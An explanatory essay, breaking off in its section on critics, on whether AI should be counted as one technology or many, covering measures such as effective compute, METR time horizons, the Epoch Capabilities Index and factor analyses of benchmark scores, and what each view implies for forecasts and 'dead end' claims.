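# One technology or many? How AI advances are counted, and what the count does to forecasts of progress

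## What is being counted when people speak of AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Nearly all of today's AI rests on neural networks. A neural network is a program containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts these slightly, example by example, until the outputs are right. The idea dates from the 1950s, but its sustained success began only around 2012. Since then, improvements have come simultaneously from new network designs, larger datasets, faster chips, new training methods, and software that lets a network use tools.

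People can agree on this history and still disagree about where it leads. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog essay on forecasting AI, lists landmarks from the first neural networks to the chatbots of 2022 and the reasoning systems of 2024. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus could accept that list, but both think the field took a wrong turn with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. According to the essay, LeCun thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as broadly capable as a person) may still come from deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, but with a different design. Marcus expects it to come from a mixture of deep learning and something else. The essay recommends extrapolating from the current trend, arguing that any replacement would probably pick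 up where language models stopped.

One person can say that the technology is nearing its limit while another says that it is not, and both can be right, because the first means a particular kind of program and the second means whichever kind performs best at the time. They may still disagree about how long a replacement would take to arrive, but that disagreement is narrower than the phrase "AI has hit a wall" suggests.

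### The parts of an AI system

Hardware, algorithms, data and tooling all contribute to AI progress. Hardware does the arithmetic. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip announced in 2016, gives up general-purpose flexibility to multiply large grids of numbers quickly. Algorithms include both the design of a network, or architecture, and the procedure for training it. The best-known advance is the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Data is the material a network learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020, learned from roughly 300 billion words and word fragments, most of them from the web. Tooling is the software around a trained model. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, is the kind of tooling called a harness. It lets a model read the files on a programmer's computer, run tests, and try again when the tests fail.

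Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, also name algorithms, computing power and data, but their fourth constituent is "domain structure" rather than tooling. By this they mean the problem environment and the range of actions open to the system. A harness does supply some of this, since giving a model a command line also determines what it can do. Their observation that each constituent has its own market, rules and pace is more useful for forecasting. A few big firms dominate chipmaking and barriers to entry are high, while the market for data remains opaque.

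A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Software uses the model to generate text by adding each predicted piece to the input and running the model again.

The transformer is one way of building such a network. An older architecture, the LSTM (long short-term memory), goes through a text in order and carries forward a running summary of what came before. A transformer takes in all the words together and calculates how much weight each word should have in interpreting every other, a process called attention. During training, the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for the previous word, so the work can be divided among the thousands of parallel circuits on a modern chip. Attention predates the transformer, and translation systems had combined it with sequential networks since 2014. "Language model" refers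 to a job, which an LSTM can also do, while "transformer" refers to a design, which is also used to process images and protein sequences. A conclusion about language models therefore doesn't automatically apply to transformers.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system makes attempts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A reasoning model typically attempts problems in mathematics or programming whose answers a computer can check. After this training, it works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use more computation on harder questions. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first prominent example.

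### Four ways to draw the boundary

Researchers had trouble deciding what counts as one technology long before AI became an industry. *Technology Structural Implications from the Extension of a Patent Search Method* (Benson and Magee, 2014) describes the choice of what to study as one of the "least repeatable" parts of research on technology. At one extreme, historians write about a single invention, such as the transistor. At the other, the economist Robert Solow treated all technology as a single quantity that explains whatever growth labour and capital do not. Most researchers work between these extremes, on "fields" whose boundaries they each set themselves.

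One option is to classify technologies by function, regardless of how they work. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, sort them into a grid by what they act on (matter, energy or information) and what they do to it (transform, transport, store, exchange or control). A battery stores energy and a calculator transforms information. For each cell, they choose measures that divide a desired output by something scarce. They measure energy storage in watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar.

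Koh and Magee then followed energy storage from 1884 to 2005. The leading battery type changed from lead-acid to lithium over that time, yet energy per kilogram and per litre kept rising roughly exponentially, with no jump at the changeover and no clear levelling off. Across the functions they studied, energy technologies improved by 3 to 13% a year and information technologies by 19 to 37%. Tracking a function in this way gives a trend that is stable over long periods but loses detail. They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to short-term projections or to projections for a particular device.

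AI systems are harder to classify by function than batteries are. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova could still describe neural networks as limited, with rare exceptions, to one task each, such as vision or language processing. A single language model now translates, summarises and writes code, so different functions no longer correspond to different systems.

Technologies can also be counted by how they work. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, and a radically new technology as one that achieves its purpose by a new or different base principle. In the 1930s people detected approaching aircraft by listening for them. Radar counts as radically new because it sent out radio pulses and picked up the echoes. James Watt's steam engine does not, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine but kept the principle.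 Arthur points out that an improvement like Watt's can matter more economically than a pure invention, and he accepts that whether a principle is new is often debatable.

Arthur argues that every technology consists of parts that are themselves technologies, each with its own purpose and principle, sometimes five or six layers deep. Whether an AI advance uses a new principle therefore depends on the layer. Attention without a running summary was arguably a new principle for relating distant words in a sentence. But the transformer learns useful behaviour from examples the same way earlier networks did, by adjusting weights to reduce error. Both descriptions are correct, so people can call the transformer a revolution or a refinement, depending on which they prefer.

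The economist Giovanni Dosi puts more weight on what practitioners know. His *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) treats a technology as a body of knowledge that includes methods, know-how and the experience of past failures as well as equipment. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, define a paradigm as a shared body of knowledge, together with a shared sense of how to improve things and a basic model of the artefact. A trajectory is the path of improvement that the paradigm opens up. In aeroplanes, it appears as regular patterns among features such as speed, range and take-off weight. Cimoli and Dosi expect such patterns to break when the underlying knowledge changes radically.

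Cimoli and Dosi look at the characteristics of a particular kind of artefact, while Koh and Magee look at how well any artefact does the job. Koh and Magee's curve could therefore continue when the leading battery changed, which only seems to contradict Cimoli and Dosi. Similarly, a smooth curve of rising AI capability is no evidence that the underlying technology has stayed the same.

The count also depends on whether "the technology" means the product or the procedure for making it. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes technologies both as artefacts and as recipes, and cites work that measures the distance between two recipes as the smallest number of operations needed to turn one into the other. Every newly trained model is a new artefact, but two models that differ only in the amount of data and computation used to train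 them may have very similar recipes, even if one can do far more than the other.

A third way to draw the boundaries is by descent. Astral Codex Ten compares AI systems to an evolutionary tree, in which a current chatbot shares a recent ancestor with other chatbots and a remote one with everything else that grew out of early neural networks. The question about AGI is then how far back it shares an ancestor with language models. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur argues more generally that combinations of existing technologies make each new one possible. His example is the triode vacuum tube, which led within about four decades to both radio broadcasting and early computers, two technologies that are closely related by descent but have little in common in function. Unlike animals, technologies can have any number of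 parents, and Arthur concedes that deciding which ones count is partly "a matter of taste".

Finally, one can count everything that has to work together as one system. Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI is becoming a large technical system, a term from the study of infrastructure such as telephone networks. Economists had been calling AI a general-purpose technology, like the electric dynamo, but Vannuccini and Prytkova think that concept is meant for individual technologies and that AI is really infrastructure. Their own proposal leaves it unclear where the system ends. They include hardware producers, data providers, regulators and buyers among those who build AI systems, and it is hard to see why electricity suppliers should be left out.

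Patents offer a rough check on whether such boundaries exist. Benson and Magee defined a technological domain by both its function and its body of knowledge, and sorted about 500,000 US patents from 1976 to 2012 into 28 domains. Only 2.9% of the patents fell into two domains, so the domains were fairly distinct. But patents in a given domain cited patents from other domains about 90% of the time. AI could likewise consist of separate technologies that each draw largely on knowledge from elsewhere.

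### Seven advances, counted four ways

Four advances came from the four components: the Tensor Processing Unit, the transformer, GPT-3 and Claude Code. Three more complete the list for the period since 2012. AlexNet (2012) was an image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips. ChatGPT (2022) came from a language model that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings of its answers. The reasoning model o1 followed in 2024.

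| Way of counting | How the seven advances group | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Function, on Koh and Magee's broad grid | All seven transform information | 1 |
| Function, more finely | Recognising images (AlexNet); doing arithmetic (Tensor Processing Unit); handling text (transformer, GPT-3, ChatGPT, o1); operating a computer (Claude Code) | 4 |
| Working principle | Learning from examples (AlexNet, transformer, GPT-3); learning from scores (ChatGPT, o1); circuits for one kind of arithmetic (Tensor Processing Unit); feeding the results of actions back to a model (Claude Code) | 4, or 5 if attention counts separately |
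| Line of descent | Chips; neural networks and what people built on them | 2, or 3 if the transformer starts a new line |
| Membership in one system | All seven, along with much that is not on the list | 1 |

These groupings are matters of judgement, and a reasonable person could move an item or two. For instance, ChatGPT learned from examples before it learned from scores, and Claude Code builds on ordinary programming tools as well as a language model. But it would be hard to rearrange the items so that all the counts agreed.

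The matching numbers are also misleading. Counting by function and counting by principle can each yield four, but only one of them groups o1 with GPT-3. The broad grid and the system view both yield one, for unrelated reasons. Someone who counts by function can extend a performance curve regardless of what produces it, while someone who counts by system can inspect the parts for one that might be holding back the rest. To make a forecast, both also need a claim about how what they have counted tends to behave.

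### What "dead end" can mean

A dead end is a technology that cannot reach a stated goal no matter how much people improve it. The phrase means little unless the speaker names both the technology and the goal. People ordinarily use it for at least three situations.

The strictest limit is one set by physics or mathematics. A heat engine can turn at most a share 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where T_cold and T_hot are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can therefore convert at most half. Better engineering can't raise this limit, though a different kind of machine, such as a fuel cell, need not obey the same formula.

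More often people mean that something better has come along, but whether it is better depends on the measure. By the end of Koh and Magee's data in 2005, lithium batteries were well ahead of lead-acid in energy per kilogram. But no other battery had beaten lead-acid in energy per dollar, and they saw no consistent trend towards one doing so. A technology that is behind can also be improving quickly. Capacitors, which store electrical charge, were improving faster than any other storage device in the study, though they still held about a hundredth as much energy per kilogram as the best batteries.

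Sometimes the money or the interest runs out. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe AI's history as phases of "hype and oblivion", with scientific advances sometimes so far apart that they gave an impression of stagnation. A line of work that people have dropped can look from outside just like one that has failed, but somebody can pick it up again.

"Language models are a dead end" could be a claim of any of these kinds. To show that they have a ceiling, one would have to argue that no language model, whatever its size or training, could reach the goal. To show that they are being overtaken, one would have to identify a rival and a measure on which it wins. The prediction that they will be abandoned is mostly about budgets. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. A cheaper rival would not show that language models have a ceiling, and a fall in investment would not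 show that they have a ceiling or that a rival has overtaken them.

### Two yardsticks

Two measures of overall AI capability come up repeatedly in these arguments. The first is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. The AI system may finish a task of that length much sooner than a person would.

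*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. The highest value on the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR gives only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not regard them as robust.

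The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models as they approach full marks, so Epoch combines many benchmarks. Its statistical model gives every AI system m a capability C_m and every benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and sets the expected score at σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Fitting this model to all the known scores puts old and new systems on one scale, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so only differences between scores are meaningful. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that OpenAI model, the highest so far. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

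Both measure function in Koh and Magee's sense. A better chip, a cleaner dataset and a new architecture can all raise the same number, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which of them did.

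## The case for judging AI as one technology

People who judge AI as one technology accept measures that don't show which component improved. They argue that AI researchers increasingly rely on one general method, that a single unit can express every kind of improvement, and that models which get better at one thing tend to get better at everything else. If they are right, a forecaster can extend one curve without knowing which component will improve next.

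### A common method

The best-known historical version of the argument comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that could use growing amounts of computation had beaten methods built on human expertise. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players know. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did far more calculation. Vision researchers eventually abandoned their hand-designed detectors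 for edges and other features.

Sutton's explanation is mostly about timing. Computation gets much cheaper, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Within one project, adding human knowledge may be the only way to do better, so researchers add it. Performance improves for a while and then levels off, and by then the added knowledge has often made the system too complicated to benefit from the cheaper computation.

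This is good evidence that the same input drove progress in several fields, but weaker evidence that those fields share a technology. The 1997 chess program worked almost entirely by search and a modern image recogniser works almost entirely by learning, so they are different technologies by Arthur's test of a common working principle. Sutton also chose prominent examples and didn't count the times researchers gave a general method more computation and it still failed.

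The methods have since become more alike. Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call this homogenization and trace it over about thirty years. Machine learning let people use the same learning algorithm for many jobs. Logistic regression, a simple way of estimating a probability, can learn to flag either spam or risky loans, for instance. Deep learning then standardised the architecture, so that convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, served for many image tasks. Now many applications share even the trained model. Developers train a foundation model, such as GPT-3, once on broad data and then adapt it to many uses.

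Audio researchers started adapting already-trained networks to new tasks later than vision and language researchers did. According to *Computer Audition* (2024), vision researchers began with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Language researchers used Google's BERT, and audio researchers used networks such as wav2vec 2.0.

In language, the convergence is now almost complete. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that practically all language models are transformers, although the design's inventors proposed it specifically for machine translation. Transformers also process images, which software cuts into patches and feeds in like words, and proteins, with amino acids in place of words. OpenAI's Whisper uses a transformer to transcribe speech. Fields further from text share less of the design, though.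 Convolutional networks remain in use for images, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, combined attention with components designed around protein geometry.

Nearly all these systems share a training procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) describes transformers trained by backpropagation as a heavily standardised framework and warns against "locking in the recipe".

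Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes the claim most bluntly in *There's Only One Idea In AI*. He thinks the one idea is a way of building layers so that the training signal doesn't fade as it travels back through them, and that somebody could have published it in 1995. This is too strong, because networks with dozens of such layers still trained poorly until researchers added shortcuts between the layers in 2015, and Cohen himself says that large networks needed more efficient structures as computers got faster. But every landmark since 2012 on the earlier list involves either training deep networks by backpropagation or a chip or tool built for such networks.

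### A common currency

If most systems learn in roughly the same way, improvements can be measured in terms of computation. The usual unit is effective compute, the physical computation used to train a model multiplied by an index of algorithmic efficiency. The index is how many times as much computation an older method would need to get the same result.

Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and its next model with 4 × 10²⁵. Before training the second, its researchers find a method that reaches any given level of performance with a third of the computation. The new model has 4 times the physical compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, so it has 12 times the effective compute. It should perform roughly as well as a model trained using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method.

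Multiplying the two numbers assumes that they are separable, which here means that the new method is worth a factor of 3 at any scale. Suppose instead that it is worth 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP but 5 at 4 × 10²⁵. The total gain is then 20, but how it divides between the chips and the method depends on which is counted first. If the chips are counted first, they contribute a factor of 4 and the method 5, but if the method is counted first, it contributes 3 and the chips almost 7.

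Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the value of algorithmic improvements from public data. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + q

where k is the return on a proportional increase in compute and q covers everything else. (They use a different letter for q.) Models from the same family share a training recipe, so q should be the same for all of them, and any difference in capability should come from compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models generally, q rose by 0.297 a year. When q rises by that amount, log F can fall by 0.297/0.168 without any loss of capability, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

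The factor could be anything from 1 to 50, depending on the statistical error and on which LLaMA family k comes from. A factor of 1 would mean that algorithms had not improved at all. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether k changes with scale, so they assumed that it doesn't. Since q covers everything except compute, it includes better data as well as better algorithms. Effective compute is a useful way to think about combining different kinds of improvement, but the estimates so far are rough.

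### One scale for many tests

Effective compute is about what goes into a model. To measure what comes out, the Epoch Capabilities Index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. For a single question, the theory assumes that

probability correct = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is the slope, or how sharply the question separates weak from strong, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

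If a question has a = 2 and b = 1, a model of ability 1 has an even chance of getting it right, because σ(0) = 0.5. A model of ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time and a model of ability 0 only 12%. With a = 0.5, the question would distinguish much less sharply between those two models, which would succeed 62% and 38% of the time.

Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If a = 2 for both tests, the third model is one unit above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test. The new model is therefore two units ahead of the old one and should score about 98% on the easy test, which it never took.

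The index does this with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The fit uses no data on dates or computation, but the capability of the leading models still rose roughly in a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year on the unstretched scale. Capability also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely, with an R² of 0.85, which means the relationship accounts for 85% of the variation.

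The index's formula assumes that AI capability is a single quantity, so the index can't be used to show that it is. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity. The evidence comes from how well the single number predicts each model's scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81. The errors had a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

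The spacing of the scale is also a problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the modelling assumptions set the intervals. This matters little for ranking two models, but it matters more for claims that progress is steady or starting to level off, since another reasonable scale could change the shape of the trend.

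### Looking for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reviews the human research and reports that the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Several groups have looked for something similar in AI. They apply factor analysis or principal component analysis to a table of models' test scores to find a few underlying quantities that could account for most of the variation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation.

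Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found the least unity. They analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which counts against the view that there is only one thing to improve.

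A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a much more unified pattern across 77 models in 21 families. Their first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though some families gained more capability than others from the same amount of compute.

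Much of the gap between 33% and 80% comes from the choice of method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a routine step that spreads the variance across factors to make each one easier to interpret. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so an unrotated first component would have captured at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27 of the variance, or about 58%. That is less than Ruan and colleagues found, but much more than a third. The sample was also small, and the three-factor model fitted it poorly by the usual statistical standards.

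Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They began with 3,862 from the repository Hugging Face and cut the list to 591 by removing near-duplicates, which they identified partly by comparing the models' names. On 12 tests, they found a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. They did not call the general factor intelligence, because it could equally be achievement, like that of a student who has studied hard for every exam.

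Two more recent analyses found one dominant dimension, though they differ on how much it explains. The factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to a single factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found that the first component explained about half the variance. Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

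| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis with rotation | Three correlated factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 or so standard benchmarks | Principal components | First component nearly 80%, top three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | A general factor and one narrower factor |
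| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | Principal components | First component about half, a borderline second |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |

The percentages depend heavily on which models go into the table. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so two tests can correlate strongly even if they would rank two models released in the same month differently.

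### Similar speeds, very different levels

Correlations show whether the same models rank highest, but forecasters also want to know whether different abilities improve at the same speed. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, many of them outside the software tasks it had used to develop the measure.

Competition mathematics, science questions and programming all had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes at that point, doubling every two to six months. Computer use, meaning tasks like clicking through web pages and desktop programs, had a time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, but it was growing about as fast, and METR put it about two years behind. That estimate is consistent with the size of the gap, since a fifty-fold increase takes between five and six doublings, or a little under two years at four months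 each.

Self-driving was an exception. METR measured it with a different method, based on Tesla's driver-assistance software, and found only about 0.6 doublings a year. That rate produces growth by a factor of 2.3 over two years, compared with a factor of 64 for something that doubles every four months. METR did not see growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any domain, but domains with rates this far apart will not advance together.

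So a single growth rate may be a fair first guess for several kinds of intellectual work, but a single time horizon is not. Applying the early-2025 time horizon for programming to office software would have been wrong by a factor of about 50. The gap may have a mundane cause. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that the tooling contributed as much as the model did.

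METR acknowledges weaknesses in these data. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR had to estimate how long the tasks take, and it had very few domains with short time horizons. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still shows the same overall pattern of similar exponential trends at different levels, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

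### What the common factor could be

Benchmark scores would look roughly the same under two different explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that there is one underlying ability and AI developers are increasing it. The contingent explanation is that models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

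A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Ten skills have nothing in common, and each improves only when a developer spends money on that skill. Richer developers spend more on all ten. If spending accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each skill, and the rest is independent luck, every pair of skills will have a correlation of 0.75. The first principal component will then capture about 78% of the variance, close to what Ruan and colleagues found, even though the example includes no general ability.

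Kearns tried to remove the effect of size directly. On 19 reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the number of weights in each model. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in analyses of this kind appears to be a proxy for scale. That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify, because size accounted for a little under half of the variation in that factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people. But the number of weights is a crude measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text, which could explain some of the remaining correlation.

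In the same thesis, Kearns also put the scores through a logistic transformation to allow for tests being too easy or too hard. The dominant factor then split into two large factors of about 41% and 37% and a smaller one, even when Kearns left model size out of the analysis. Whether AI seems to have one general ability or two may therefore depend on how the analyst treats scores near 0 and 100%.

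Shared training targets are another possible source of the correlation. Anthropic concentrated on training Claude to write and run code, and this did not also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It gives more weight to how much developers are spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if improving one skill improved all the others. But it notes that training on such data might still generalise well.

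A benchmark has to be cheap to run and easy to score, and METR points out that these properties also make it easy to improve performance on a task by reinforcement learning. METR also suspects that people tend to publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which used unusual coding tasks and allowed only five attempts. If researchers mostly measure the things that developers are working on, the measurements will be more closely correlated than AI abilities in general are.

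Defenders of the one-technology view can accept most of this and reply that a forecast doesn't require a single mechanism. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform on tasks that involve taking actions, using only its scores on simpler benchmarks and a relationship they had fitted to weaker models. They didn't need to know why the abilities were correlated. Epoch AI similarly argues that even if the correlation is contingent, developers could keep all the scores rising by working on every ability at once, for as long as they had the data and computation.

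That is a reasonable reply, but it changes what the forecast is about. If there is one underlying ability, a skill that nobody has thought to train should improve with the rest. If there are many, someone has to pay for each improvement, so a forecast of AI in general is partly a forecast of developers' budgets and which skills they choose to fund. The evidence so far doesn't settle which view is closer to the truth. It justifies grouping mathematics, programming and question-answering together when forecasting the next few years, but gives much less support for including driving or nursing.

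### What this means for dead ends

On the one-technology view, AI can keep advancing after one of its components stops improving. Suppose that physical compute grows 4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold every year, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If physical compute then stops growing, effective compute still triples each year, and a 12-fold increase takes about two years and three months instead of one year. Ho and colleagues get a similar result from their data. They estimate that with training compute frozen, capability would still rise by around 0.3 units a year, compared with the recent trend of 0.55, although the true figure could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5.

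These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without bigger computers to test them on. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Sutton's history also suggests that a dead end for one method need not be a dead end for the field. Hand-coded chess knowledge did level off, but someone who concluded in 1990 that computer chess would too would have been wrong. Similarly, a proof that language models can't reach AGI would not prove that AI can't, though a replacement might be slow to arrive. Go programs took twenty years after Kasparov's defeat to beat the best human players.

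Homogenization also creates a risk for the one-technology forecaster. Bommasani and colleagues warned that applications adapted from the same foundation model inherit its defects. Shared training methods raise a similar worry. If text runs short, systems that learn from video or from playing games against themselves may be able to keep improving. But if backpropagation through deep networks had its own limit, vision, speech and language would all run into it, and no separate line of work of comparable size could take over.

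## The case for judging AI as many technologies

People who say that AI is many technologies may mean that the products sold as AI, such as chatbots, credit scores and programs that predict protein shapes, have little to do with one another. Or they may mean that AI's methods replace one another over time, so that language models could stop improving while AI kept advancing through other methods.

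These claims support different forecasts. Someone who thinks only that the products differ won't predict progress in credit scoring from the success of chatbots, but needn't have a view on how much chatbots will improve. Someone who thinks only that methods replace one another can expect language models to stall and AI as a whole to keep improving.

### Unlike products under one name

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor say the word "AI" causes the same confusion, because ChatGPT has almost nothing in common with the program a bank uses to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan.

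Narayanan and Kapoor worry that sellers exploit the habit of treating AI as one technology. A buyer who has been impressed by a chatbot has learned nothing about whether a tool for predicting crime or illness works. Some American courts use programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial, and Narayanan and Kapoor say these do only slightly better than a coin flip. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer claimed roughly 83% accuracy, but one hospital system later checked and found that it did much worse.

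The roboticist Rodney Brooks repeated the comparison in a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Language Log's *“AI” == “vehicle”?* quotes him as saying that it is impossible to say almost anything about "vehicles", since any statement will be true of only a small fraction of them. That is too strong, because a cheaper battery improves bicycles, cars and buses, so anyone who knows that batteries are getting cheaper can predict something about all three. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that chips are getting faster can predict something about many AI products, though not all of them.

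In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. Bender traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The applicants needed a label that would unite their varied interests, including programming languages and neural networks, and separate them from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply the term to programs for protein prediction, Go, translation, transcription, recommendations, face matching and text generation. Bender argues that these are separate systems, each "purpose-built", even where they share components. Treating them as one thing would make it seem to learn as flexibly as a person.

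People tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in 1966. Bender thinks that calling everything "AI" lets salespeople give the same impression of products that don't produce text.

Bender also separates three meanings of "generalization", which helps to explain how AI can share a method and still consist of many systems. In the first, a system can work on new examples of the task it learned. In the second, a type of algorithm can work on many kinds of data, although each system trained with it does one job. In the third, researchers aim for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. Evidence that transformers handle text, images and proteins shows the second kind of generalization, and Bender thinks researchers too often present such results as progress towards the third.

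Both arguments imply that success at protein folding is no evidence that a program can predict crime. The best reason is that the tasks differ, as does the information available for them, which would be true even if the two programs were identical. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, and AlphaFold could learn from many thousands of structures that laboratories had already measured. Whether a defendant will commit a crime depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Even the same method, such as logistic regression, might do well at flagging spam and badly at predicting crime.

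### What three critics think is missing

LeCun, Marcus and Sutton all make the claim about methods. Each expects AI to go well beyond what language models can do, but they disagree about what is missing.

LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world. He has called language models a dead end, including at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that there are still no robots "that can accomplish what a 10-year-old can accomplish" (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). There are also no fully autonomous cars, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He concluded that language, unlike the real world, "turns out to be easy".

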